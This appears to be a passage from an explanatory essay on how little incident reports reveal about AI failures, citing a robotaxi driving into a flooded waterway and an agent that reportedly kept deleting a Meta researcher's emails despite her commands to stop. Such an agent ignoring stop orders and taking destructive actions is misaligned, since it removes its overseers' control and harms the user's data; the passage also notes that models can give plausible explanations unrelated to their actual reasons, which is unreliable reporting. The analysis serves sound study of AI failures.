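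Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they happen. In one incident, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. To work out how often this happens, we would need to know how many flooded roads Waymo's cars had met and avoided, but uneventful trips do not make the news. The shopping studies count every visit, so they can give an error rate, but the errors in them have no bad consequences. To estimate the danger, we would need to know both the error rate and the consequences of errors for the same system.

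Case reports are even weaker evidence about what a system was trying to do. In another incident, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite her commands to stop. The report is consistent with an agent that lost track of an instruction, one that misunderstood which emails she wanted to keep, or one that prioritized finishing its task over obeying her. An agent's own explanation may not help much, since a model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did.

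Crash investigators can use flight recordings to trace each command back through the software to a sensor reading. The closest equivalent with a language model is to run the same situation many times and change one thing, such as repeating the order to stop just before the agent acts. None of these systems was strictly myopic, so the cases can't show whether myopia would have helped. Claude's shop was supposed to make a profit over weeks, and MCAS had no preferences about the present or the future.
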